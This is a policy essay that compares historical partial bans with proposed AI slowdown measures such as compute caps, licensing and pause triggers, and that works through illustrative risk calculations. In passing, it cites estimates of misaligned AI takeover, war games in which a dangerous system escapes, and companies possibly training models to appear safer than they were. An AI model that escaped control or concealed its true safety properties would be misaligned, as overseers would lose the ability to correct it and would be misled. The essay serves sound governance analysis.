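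The drop in warheads is weaker evidence. The world's stockpile roughly doubled after the 1963 treaty, reaching its peak of 70,000 in 1986. Since disarmament began only after those 23 years of building, other causes must have contributed a lot to it, most obviously Gorbachev.

The treaty was a substitute for a comprehensive ban only if a comprehensive ban would have come sooner without it. None was available in 1963. Even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections, the Senate might well have rejected a full ban. A better argument for calling the treaty a substitute is that if fallout had continued, the protests would have too, and governments might have accepted a full ban by about 1970. This is plausible but can't be proven. The partial ban was also valuable in its own right because it stopped most of the fallout.

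### A pause that lasted until the review was ready

In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains to watch, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic. In 2014 a series of accidents at US government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, made an escape seem more plausible.

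That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists with existing projects to pause voluntarily while advisers worked out a permanent policy. Within months the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let several projects resume.

The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department had a review procedure in place. A committee would examine proposals to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens and advise whether to fund them. It met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. It approved work by both teams whose experiments had started the controversy.

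Critics of the research saw the pause as clearly a substitute for a halt. Like the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, it was designed to last only until a review process existed. Once that process was ready, the reason for the pause disappeared, and the reviewers approved most of the virus research they considered.

The Covid-19 pandemic then gave critics a much larger audience, because the virus might have leaked from a laboratory. Scientists still disagree about whether it did or whether it came from animals. The Biden administration issued a broader review policy, due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In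 September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed with no new policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work.

The replacement took more than 14 months. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for experiments on any pathogen if they have one of seven outcomes, such as making it spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Scientists who fail to report a violation can lose federal funds for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed guidance. The suspension ordered in 2025 continues until they finish it and the review system is running.

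The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, and the government says such a ban would take a new law. The policy's wording is also vague. Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The same article reports that 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

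The review procedures did supply a definition for the 2026 ban, whose seven outcomes match, almost word for word, a list in a 2012 policy that only required extra oversight. But the will to impose a ban came from a pandemic and a new president, and all of these policies were executive actions that a later president could replace. American supervision of frontier AI currently has the same weakness.

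### Whaling quotas

Fifteen countries signed a whaling convention in 1946, and its commission set an annual limit for the Antarctic of 16,000 "blue whale units". One unit was a blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. This was a poor design in several ways:

- The limit was much too high.
- It covered all species together, so fleets could go on killing the rarest, a blue whale being the most valuable catch for a single chase.
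- For years it had no national shares, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the total ran out.
- Any country could exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days.

Enforcement was no better. Inspectors came from the whalers' own countries until an international observer scheme began in 1972. The Soviet fleet failed to report almost 180,000 of the whales it killed. By the early 1970s only a few hundred Antarctic blue whales were left, down from more than 200,000.

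In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The commission refused, and its scientific committee said that a ban covering all species had no scientific justification. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. The measure needed 24 votes, three-quarters of those cast for or against. Whaling countries had until the 1985–86 season to stop.

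On one reading, the quotas prepared the way for the moratorium. Scientists working for the commission had built up estimates of whale numbers, and their warnings in the early 1960s led it to cut the Antarctic limit by more than two-thirds within a few years. By 1982 the commission had the power to act, and the moratorium was legally another quota, set at zero. A legislature could tighten a compute cap in the same way.

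On the second reading, the quotas failed until the commission's membership changed. It had about 15 members in the early 1970s, and 37 took part in the 1982 vote. Many new members had never hunted whales, and campaigners had encouraged some to join. Several old members no longer had a reason to object, because Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s as whales grew scarce and vegetable oils replaced whale oil in margarine and soap.

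The second reading explains the vote better. The scientific committee never recommended the moratorium, so its work can't have been decisive, although its uncertainty about the numbers helped those who argued for caution. The first reading explains why there was a body for the new members to join. Without one, they might have found another route, such as the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, but that would have restricted only trade.

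The moratorium has lasted partly because any quota above zero would also need three-quarters of the votes. But Norway, which objected to it, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, Iceland resumed in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. Commercial whalers now kill roughly a thousand whales a year or fewer, compared with tens of thousands in the 1960s.

The same route looks difficult for AI, because the United States and China could leave a body that outvoted them, as Japan left the whaling commission. The commission could also fail for decades and still succeed later, because most whale species survived in numbers large enough to recover.

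### The cases compared

Ozone appears twice in this table, because the American aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol had such different results.

| | Aerosol ban, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Test ban, 1963 | Virus funding pause, 2014 | Whaling quotas, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it remove the visible harm? | It removed the most visible use | No, the ozone hole remained | Yes, apart from French and Chinese tests | Partly, by stopping the most alarming experiments | No, whale numbers kept falling |
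| Was a review built in? | No | Yes, at least every four years | No, and three countries could veto changes | Yes, but its completion ended the pause | Yes, every year |
| Did substitutes exist? | Yes, cheap ones | Companies developed them after the treaty | Yes, underground tests | For some research questions | Increasingly, vegetable oils |
| Who gained from continuing? | Makers of CFCs for other uses | CFC producers, until they could sell replacements | Armed forces and weapons laboratories | A small group of researchers | A few fleets, fewer each decade |
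| Could others check compliance? | Yes, in shops | Mostly, from trade records and air samples | Yes, from abroad | Yes for federal grants, hardly for other work | Poorly before 1972 |
| What followed? | No further limits for nine years | Near-total phaseout agreed within five years | Full ban adopted after 33 years, not in force | Review in 2017, federal funding ban in 2026 | Moratorium agreed after 36 years |

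The limits that grew into near-total bans differed in two ways from those that stalled. Under the Montreal Protocol and the whaling quotas, the harm stayed visible and regular meetings could change the limits. The aerosol ban and the test ban removed the visible part of the problem and had no such meetings. But regular review was plainly not enough to protect the whales, whose numbers collapsed under a commission that met every year.

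In these cases, good verification didn't predict whether governments would later tighten a limit. They could monitor the test ban easily and the whaling quotas hardly at all. The 1963 limit stopped where it did because negotiators banned what they could check. Verification still matters just as much for a halt, because a moratorium that fleets could secretly ignore would have saved far fewer whales.

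The effect of a substitute depended mainly on what it replaced. Vegetable oil and new refrigerants replaced the harmful products themselves, so industry had less reason to resist a full ban. Underground tests replaced only the banned method of testing, which let weapons development continue. If an AI measure pushed companies from training larger models to improving algorithms, the result would be more like underground testing.

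Frontier AI most resembles nuclear testing in who gains from continuing. The AI industry is growing, armed forces want its products, and each government worries about what its rival would do if it stopped. Whalers who were running out of whales and chemical companies with a replacement to sell were much easier to persuade to accept limits.

### How little these cases can prove

Without the virus pause, whose result is mixed, four outcomes remain, two of each kind. A feature unrelated to the outcome and assigned to each case by coin toss would still separate the two kinds perfectly one time in eight. With five such features, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (7/8)^5, or about 49%, and the chance that at least two do is about 12%. Even these odds make the pattern look stronger than it is, because anyone filling in the table already knows the outcomes, and some entries are open to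 judgment. For example, someone else could reasonably say that the aerosol ban removed no visible harm, since nobody could see ozone loss in 1978.

The choice of cases matters even more. Someone arguing that partial limits lead to full ones could cite Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807, which came before the abolition of slavery in most of its empire in 1833, or the American cuts in leaded petrol in the 1970s, which ended in a ban. Someone arguing the opposite could cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships but led countries to compete in building cruisers instead, or the pause that geneticists declared on some experiments in 1974, which was replaced by guidelines that NIH soon relaxed.

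Well-known cases are also a biased sample. People remember the whaling commission because it eventually stopped most whaling, and few would write about its quotas if it had dissolved in 1960. A fairer test would select partial limits before looking at what followed them, and would include those that lapsed with little notice.

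## Writing a partial measure so that it can be tightened

In the historical cases, both of the limits that grew into near-total bans came with regular meetings that could change the numbers. Anyone drafting a partial AI slowdown has to decide whether to include such meetings. They must also choose what to limit, when the limit starts, what ends it, what companies must report, and what happens if a rival country joins or refuses.

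### What to limit

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post by the blogger felipecalerof, says a government can cap, tax or otherwise regulate the use of AI, training runs, research as a whole or data centers. According to the post, the final training run takes only about a tenth of a company's research compute, though this estimate is based mostly on one company in one year. A cap on training runs therefore doesn't restrict most of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

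A cap is better than a tax for harms that arrive suddenly past some point, while a tax suits harms that grow smoothly. A tax lets the most valuable work continue, but it weakens over time as companies become willing to pay more. A cap is more useful for a later halt, because a government can keep lowering it until development stops.

The AI Futures Project has suggested two limits that aren't based on compute. Under one, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the other, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. Three companies at that level would together create a risk of about 40% over 17 months, and the project admits the figure is enormously high. It still considers a risk limit the best option if the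 assessors are competent and the government is honest. But a government could use the risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, and foreign inspectors would find them much harder to check than a FLOP count.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a law caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed that size already by February, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the cap would have an effect at once. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two years a run at the cap can do what first took

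10^26 × 3² = 9 × 10^26 FLOP

The cap has to fall threefold a year merely to stand still.

Threefold may well be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates a rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. The estimate is meant to include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

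| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years, a fixed cap of 10^26 permits what first took | Cap needed after two years to stand still | Years until that cap reaches 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^24 | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 | 1.2 |

At Ho's central estimate of algorithmic progress, a cap meant only to hold AI capabilities steady would have to fall within two years to 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A regulator that began by monitoring sites with 100,000 chips would have those two years to learn how to find sites with 1,000.

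Other estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the central rate at sixfold. Gundlach gets about 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, but holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses older estimates close to threefold. Ho says his own number might change from one day to the next.

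A cap on training runs might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. If runs stopped growing, such gains would mostly stop too. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because runs were growing, and that under a lasting limit they might learn to get more out of small ones. Ho also thinks better data explains much of the progress, and a cap on new runs would still let companies use their existing large models to produce such data.

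With this much uncertainty, any schedule fixed in advance will be wrong. If the law cuts the cap threefold a year but the compute needed for a given set of abilities falls tenfold, then after two years the cap permits models that would have taken 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP to train at the start. The cap has in effect loosened elevenfold. If the two rates are swapped, it has tightened elevenfold. A supporter of a halt would much prefer the second error. The law could set a default cut and have a technical panel correct it each year by finding the smallest training run that achieves a fixed set of abilities.

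### When the limit starts

The argument for waiting is that safety research achieves more with more capable systems, so time gained later is more useful. felipecalerof adds that a slowdown ending before the dangerous stage may gain no time during that stage, because of the overhang it leaves.

Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but they all want to do so by the time of the "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They also recognize that waiting is risky, because the government might change its mind, or AI might pass a more dangerous milestone before everyone agrees that it has passed this one.

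A law that takes effect only when a trigger is met has to define that trigger, and small differences in the definition can change which models meet it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Only Astra would have met a trigger of 165 on the first index, and only Fable on the second.

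The trigger also has to come before the dangerous model exists. Barnett points out that a country probably can't prove to others that it has deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needed 100,000 chips for training may run on a few.

The best compromise is probably a law that starts reporting, inspections and the chip register at once, and starts the limit at the trigger or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Even if the trigger never came, the government would have built much of what it would need for a halt.

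### What ends it

An expiry date makes a bill easier to pass and protects against mistakes. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates as one way to stop an international body from entrenching its power. But companies can wait for the limit to expire. A review date gives some of the same protection if Congress has to reconsider the limit by then and the limit stays in force if Congress can't agree.

A law could also keep the limit in force until there is an international agreement. This would avoid a gap between the limit and the agreement, but a rival that benefits from American restraint could prolong the limit by refusing to sign.

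A safety standard fits a global halt best, since a halt lasts until agreed conditions are met, but it is hard to decide how high to set the standard. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus, because delay also does harm. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that dangers other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, carry an existential risk of roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival.

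### Who may tighten it

A ratchet is a rule or process that makes limits easier to tighten than to loosen. In the United States, an agency could be allowed to lower a cap by itself, while only Congress could raise it. An international council could lower the cap by a simple majority but need three-quarters of the votes to raise it. Parties to the ozone treaty can already tighten a limit by vote, and a three-quarters rule has helped keep the whaling moratorium in place.

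A schedule can work without any vote. felipecalerof suggests, as one option, brakes that tighten or loosen on a preset schedule unless someone overrides them. If the schedule lowers a cap over time, the limit stays intact when the legislature deadlocks, whereas under a fixed cap deadlock loosens the limit.

No American law can guarantee that a cap will only tighten, because a later Congress can repeal it. The law also has to state the agency's powers explicitly. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic and political importance, and stopping frontier AI would surely be one. If the law said only that the agency may "adjust" the cap, a court might well strike down an adjustment that ended frontier training.

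A ratchet may also lead legislators to start with a weak cap if they know they can't easily undo a mistake.

### What companies report

The most useful information is how each company divides its compute among customers, training, other research and safety work. The figures should include failed runs. They should also include subsidiaries' work, so that a company can't stay below the limit by splitting itself up. Regulators could roughly check the research figure by subtracting customers' use from the company's total. The AI Futures Project would also have companies disclose safety incidents and whether they had trained their models to appear safer than they were.

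Companies may resist even the basic figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic also called off a review of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any findings. A legal duty to report would mean companies could no longer choose whether to disclose this information.

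### If a rival joins or refuses

OpenAI has had a reciprocity clause since April 2025, but it only lets the company loosen its requirements. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025)). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

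A law should allow its limit to be tightened or loosened. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States respond in kind if China adopts similar rules, and relax its own limit if China accelerates. A draft clause might provide that both countries' caps fall to a lower joint figure within 90 days of China accepting a cap that inspectors can check. If China refused, the American cap would stay fixed for a year and could then rise no faster than China's largest training runs.

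American companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the size of those runs, so the estimate should come from a body that gets no funding or evidence from them. Like any provision that makes a moratorium easier to end, this clause weakens the signal to China, but it lets the United States go first even if it is less confident that China will follow.

### Three designs

felipecalerof's own proposal combines three limits: a cap on each company's research compute for the year, a progressive tax just below the cap, and a cap on single training runs. The last one stops companies from spending the whole allowance on one giant run. In an invented example, a company's 100,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The research cap is 6 × 10^26, the tax starts at 3 × 10^26, and no run may exceed 10^26. The company could do six of the largest permitted runs and no other research, or fewer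 runs and more experiments, and sell the other half of its compute to customers.

This design assumes that development continues. Companies with an approved safety case, a structured argument that their next step is safe, get a larger research allowance. The post favors slow progress over a pause in most cases, but says a pause could be right if the danger arrived suddenly or without good warning signs. A government could use the same machinery for a halt by cutting both caps, but by then it would be collecting tax on the research it had to stop. Caps on each company also mainly restrict the leaders, so more companies could reach the frontier.

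Carlsmith prefers a staged regime in which developers stop at each new level of capability until a neutral body certifies that they meet the standard for going on. Limits on compute can tighten as algorithms improve. Carlsmith expects development to resume, and thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Yet this design comes closest to a halt, because developers may not proceed until someone shows that proceeding is safe. If every country joined and nobody could meet the standard, the regime would be a global halt.

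Carlsmith says, though, that it may make sense to change the standard if unapproved projects are catching up. He calculates that if the compute needed halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. At Ho's tenfold rate it would take one year, although algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause.

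Certification is also much harder between rivals than within one country. An American company's safety case would contain secrets that it could hardly show to Chinese inspectors. A plain halt could therefore be easier to run internationally than a regime that lets certified projects proceed, because inspectors would have no safety cases to read.

The remaining design is a pause that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It tends to attract the widest support, because nobody has to stop anything they are already doing and few people will defend building a system that has proved dangerous.

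OpenAI tried a voluntary version in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and tightened its monitoring, which added about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitored. It cited both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for these steps.

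OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). The trigger slowed some work, at real cost, but only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the evidence and OpenAI's leadership decides.

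A law could use the same tests and give the decision to a regulator. It would still be written on the assumption that development will resume once developers have added safeguards. It could lead to a halt only if the standard for resuming were high and other countries applied the same standard.

### How such measures fail

| Failure | How it shows | What the text could include |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying raises the threshold | The number goes up, or stays put while algorithms improve | A scheduled fall, and more votes to raise the cap than to lower it |
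| Governments exempt themselves | Chips move to classified sites, often before the limit starts | Government chips count towards the national total |
| The limit expires with nothing built | Halfway through, the agency has few inspectors and has tested no methods | The limit continues until the agency meets stated milestones and developers meet the safety standard |
| Someone redefines the trigger | A rewrite begins just as a model meets it | The old trigger applies until an outside body approves a new one |
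| Inspectors depend on the companies | Redacted findings, cancelled checks, staff leaving for the companies | Funding from a compulsory levy, and a legal right to the data |
| Companies relabel research as customer use | Reported customer use grows much faster than sales | A separate cap on single training runs, which are harder to disguise |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached the framework's thresholds. The new rules could be weaker or stricter. A fair test is whether they would have let Astra through without a pause. Anthropic's case is clearer because its February rewrite weakened its promise to pause.

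Inspectors that rely on a company for access can still criticize it, as METR did with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR's independence was limited in the November assessment, because Anthropic still controlled what METR could check and publish.

Government exemptions may be the hardest failure to prevent. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that a state with no secret research programme would struggle to prove that it has none. A long delay between passing a law and enforcing it would make both problems worse.

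### Whether to say where it leads

A measure openly designed to lead to a halt will probably attract more opposition. Companies that could accept a modest cap would fight one that might fall to zero, and some legislators would support pacing but not a ban. felipecalerof mentions the argument for passing a weak version first, because it is easier, and tightening it later. The post also gives an opposing argument, that a government with the power to slow AI will use it even when it is the wrong tool. Carlsmith suspects that designs with no plan for letting development continue are less likely to pass, though he concedes that "just shut it all down" is simpler and may suit many people pushing for restraint.

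One reply is that opponents can recognize a cap that an agency may lower without limit as a possible halt, whatever its sponsors call it. If the text leaves that power vague, the agency may lose in court when it tries to use it. Sponsors can still leave the law's purpose open. The law can state exactly when the agency must stop development and when it must let development proceed, and people who expect that the agency will never have to stop anything can vote for it too.

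Being honest about a partial measure's limits may also reduce support for it less than sponsors fear. That was the case in the climate experiments, although nobody there was spending money to defeat the nudge.

The choice depends on how much openness lowers a bill's chance of passing. Suppose the open version has a 20% chance of passing and, if passed, would raise the chance of a halt by 6 percentage points, while a vaguer version has a 30% chance of passing and would raise it by 1. On average, the open version then raises the chance of a halt by 1.2 points and the vague one by 0.3. With these chances of passing, the vague version would be better only if it had more than two-thirds of the open one's effect, which is unlikely for a fixed cap with an expiry date.

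## A worked comparison of three measures

A well-drafted measure can still be a bad one to support, because its value also depends on how dangerous AI is and how likely a halt was to begin with. The comparison here covers:

- the data center moratorium, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wrote it
- compulsory US licensing, under which an agency has to approve every large training run, inspects the sites and publishes its standards
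- a cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run, agreed by the United States and China, with a shared register of chips, inspections by both sides and scheduled cuts.

This licensing law is stronger than some real proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one that would require a federal body to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them, and developers could release a model if the body missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a check constrains companies only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

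### Answers to the six questions

| Question | Data center moratorium | US licensing | US-China compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could a halt reuse? | A list of sites without chip counts | Inspectors, a legal definition, practice in refusing | The same, plus checks that both sides have tested |
| What happens to public demand? | People notice the costs, but opponents of data centers may be satisfied, and the cause may become partisan | Voters may feel reassured | Voters may feel even more reassured, but a halt looks more achievable |
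| Who gains a stake in continuing? | Hardly anyone | Licence holders and the agency | Companies that do well under the cap |
| How do rivals respond? | China catches up, and chips and money move abroad | Little changes unless the agency often refuses | Some work moves to third countries and hidden sites |
| What builds up? | Algorithms | Chips, algorithms and money | Chips and algorithms |
| Who can tighten it? | Congress | The agency, if the law clearly says so | Both governments together, or the schedule |

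### The break-even sum

To turn these answers into a verdict, add up three effects on the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points:

net cut in risk = direct cut from delay − harm from leakage and overhang + (change in the chance of a halt × what a halt is worth)

The value of a halt is the risk without one minus the risk with one. Suppose a measure cuts risk by 1 percentage point after subtracting leakage and overhang, and a halt would cut it by 40. The measure breaks even if it lowers the chance of a halt by 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percentage points. If it lowers the chance by 1 point, it still reduces risk by a net 0.6 points, but if it lowers the chance by 5 points, it increases risk by a net 1 point.

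The less likely a halt is, the less harm a substitute can do by preventing one. If the chance of a halt is only 1%, a measure that rules it out completely loses 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 points.

### Two assessors

Ruth and Omar are imaginary, and all their inputs are illustrations.

Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% without a halt and 10% with one that lasts. She also gives any halt a 50% chance of breaking down, which would return the risk to 90%, so a halt would lower the risk by an average of 0.5 × 80, or 40 percentage points. She thinks a halt has a 20% chance of happening.

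Omar puts the risk at 25% without a halt and 5% with a lasting one. With the same chance of breakdown, a halt would lower his estimate of the risk by 10 percentage points, but he gives it only a 1% chance of happening. He also expects a US moratorium to push a lot of development abroad, and *Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules carry this risk.

Ruth and Omar both assume that the moratorium causes a delay of nine months, licensing six and the cap eighteen. Ruth values a year's delay at 4 points, and Omar values it at 1.

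| | Direct cut | Leakage and overhang | Change in chance of a halt | What that change is worth | Net cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: moratorium | 3 | 1 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ruth: licensing | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.4 | 1.9 |
| Ruth: cap | 6 | 1.5 | +8 | +3.2 | 7.7 |
| Omar: moratorium | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| Omar: licensing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Omar: cap | 1.5 | 0.6 | +1 | +0.1 | 1.0 |

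They disagree only about the moratorium. Ruth expects it to make a halt less likely but supports it anyway, because she values the nine months more than she minds that drop in likelihood.

The column for the change in the chance of a halt is the least certain, and even the sign is disputed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China might want a deal once it realised that it wouldn't catch up by default. A US freeze that helped China catch up would weaken that motive, which is one reason for Ruth's −2. But Kokotajlo now wishes his team's scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. He thinks China would take the talks more seriously if the United States had already made real sacrifices.

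### Which inputs reverse the verdict

Each cell shows how far one input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse a verdict.

| Input | Ruth drops the moratorium | Ruth drops licensing | Omar backs the moratorium | Omar drops licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's delay | Below 2.4 | Below 0.2 | Above 2.1 | Below 0.6 |
| Harm from leakage and overhang | Above 2.2 | Above 2.4 | Below 0.7 | Above 0.5 |
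| Change in chance of a halt | Below −5 | Below −3.75 | Above +7.5 | Impossible |
| What a halt is worth | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Changing the value of a halt doesn't reverse any of these verdicts. Even if Ruth were sure that a halt would last, which would make it worth 80 points, the moratorium would still come out ahead by 0.4. The value of a halt matters only when a measure also greatly changes the chance of one. For Omar, the column for the chance of a halt hardly matters, and he could spend his time estimating leakage instead.

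Support for the cap is the hardest to reverse. Ruth would oppose it only if it lowered the chance of a halt by more than 11 percentage points. Omar would oppose it only if leakage and overhang did nearly three times as much harm as he expects.

The design of a licensing law matters more than most of these inputs. If the agency couldn't refuse anything, the law might gain six weeks, worth about 0.5 points to Ruth, and do 0.1 points of harm through leakage. But it could still reassure voters, and if that lowered the chance of a halt by 2 percentage points, her total would be −0.4. She should then oppose the law, even though it looks like a weaker version of one she supports.

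### What the sum leaves out

The calculation gives a halt the same value whenever it comes. In the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's team has run, the United States and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a dangerous system had escaped. A measure that brought a halt forward by a year could therefore be very valuable even if it left the overall chance of a halt unchanged.

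It also leaves out what the world loses by waiting, which Carlsmith's estimates put at 0.1 to 1 point for each year of delay. At the high end, the world would lose 0.5 points from six months of licensing and 1.5 points from eighteen months of the cap, so Omar would oppose both. Ruth would still support all three measures.

The sum also leaves out a smaller point, that the direct cut helps only if no halt follows. Allowing for this lowers Ruth's figure for the cap from 7.7 to about 6.4 and changes none of the verdicts. Other harms are missing from the sum too, such as a president using a licensing agency against companies he dislikes.

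For a campaigner, the comparison's most important omission is the chance that each measure passes. Suppose a year of Ruth's work would raise that chance by 1 percentage point for the moratorium, 5 for licensing and half a percentage point for the cap. Multiplying these gains by her totals gives values of about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.04 points. By this measure, licensing is the best use of her year, although the cap would be four times as valuable as licensing if adopted. Licensing does seem closer to a vote. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Senate Commerce Committee has been planning to consider legislation on frontier AI.

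### What published forecasts add

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes several policies that the United States might choose in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the odds that five *AI 2040* authors gave each policy. It also reports estimates by one of them, Eli Lifland, of the risk that misaligned AI takes over.

| Policy | Authors' odds that it happens | Lifland's risk of takeover |
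|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 28% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's AI and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| Plan C+: US regulation without sabotage | 8–25% | 55% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% |

Kokotajlo gave the race a 30% chance. Plan S, the shutdown that most resembles a halt, has no figure of its own and falls under "Other". The 80,000 Hours summary gives Plan A or something like it slightly higher odds, 5% to 20%.

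These odds date from before the employees' statement on pacing. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Kokotajlo revised his probabilities in response and became substantially more optimistic about the choices ahead. Kokotajlo described the numbers as guesses and said the revision also reflected other evidence from the previous two months, so it doesn't measure the effect of the statement alone. He told Lawfare on 3 August that, until recently, the companies had basically said they were going to race.

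The evidence since then has been mixed. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), written shortly before the September summit, advised against relying on a slowdown but also against ruling one out. Trump and Xi have now met twice without limiting any training run.

Ruth's 20% estimate for a halt therefore looks high, since a halt requires more of both governments than Plan A does. If she lowered it to 5%, the moratorium could lose at most 0.05 × 40, or 2 points, by ruling out a halt. It also gains 2 points from delay after leakage and overhang, so she would no longer need to know whether it was a substitute.

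Her 90% risk is easier to defend, because it matches Kokotajlo's figure for a race. Omar's 25% is well below the lowest of the five authors' figures, Ryan Greenblatt's 45%. In earlier estimates, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% with ten years of strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort on safety.

Lifland's numbers would change the comparison much more. He puts the risk 20 points lower with US regulation than with a race, although the most dangerous stage lasts only about half a year longer. The AI Futures Project used a larger gap in an August illustration, from 75% to about 40%. If a licensing law directly cut risk by 20 points, it would be worth passing even if it ruled out Ruth's halt, since losing the halt would add only 8 points of risk. Lifland says he is not at all confident in his precise figures, and his estimate assumes that regulation starts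 close to the dangerous stage, when time is most valuable.

Some people who want a halt would reject that estimate. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the companies continue roughly as they have, and thought that regulating research while letting it continue would barely help. If the direct cut is zero, licensing has to raise the chance of a halt by 1.25 points to make up for the leakage and overhang Ruth estimates. So people who agree about the danger can disagree about licensing, depending on whether they think safety researchers would make good use of the extra time.

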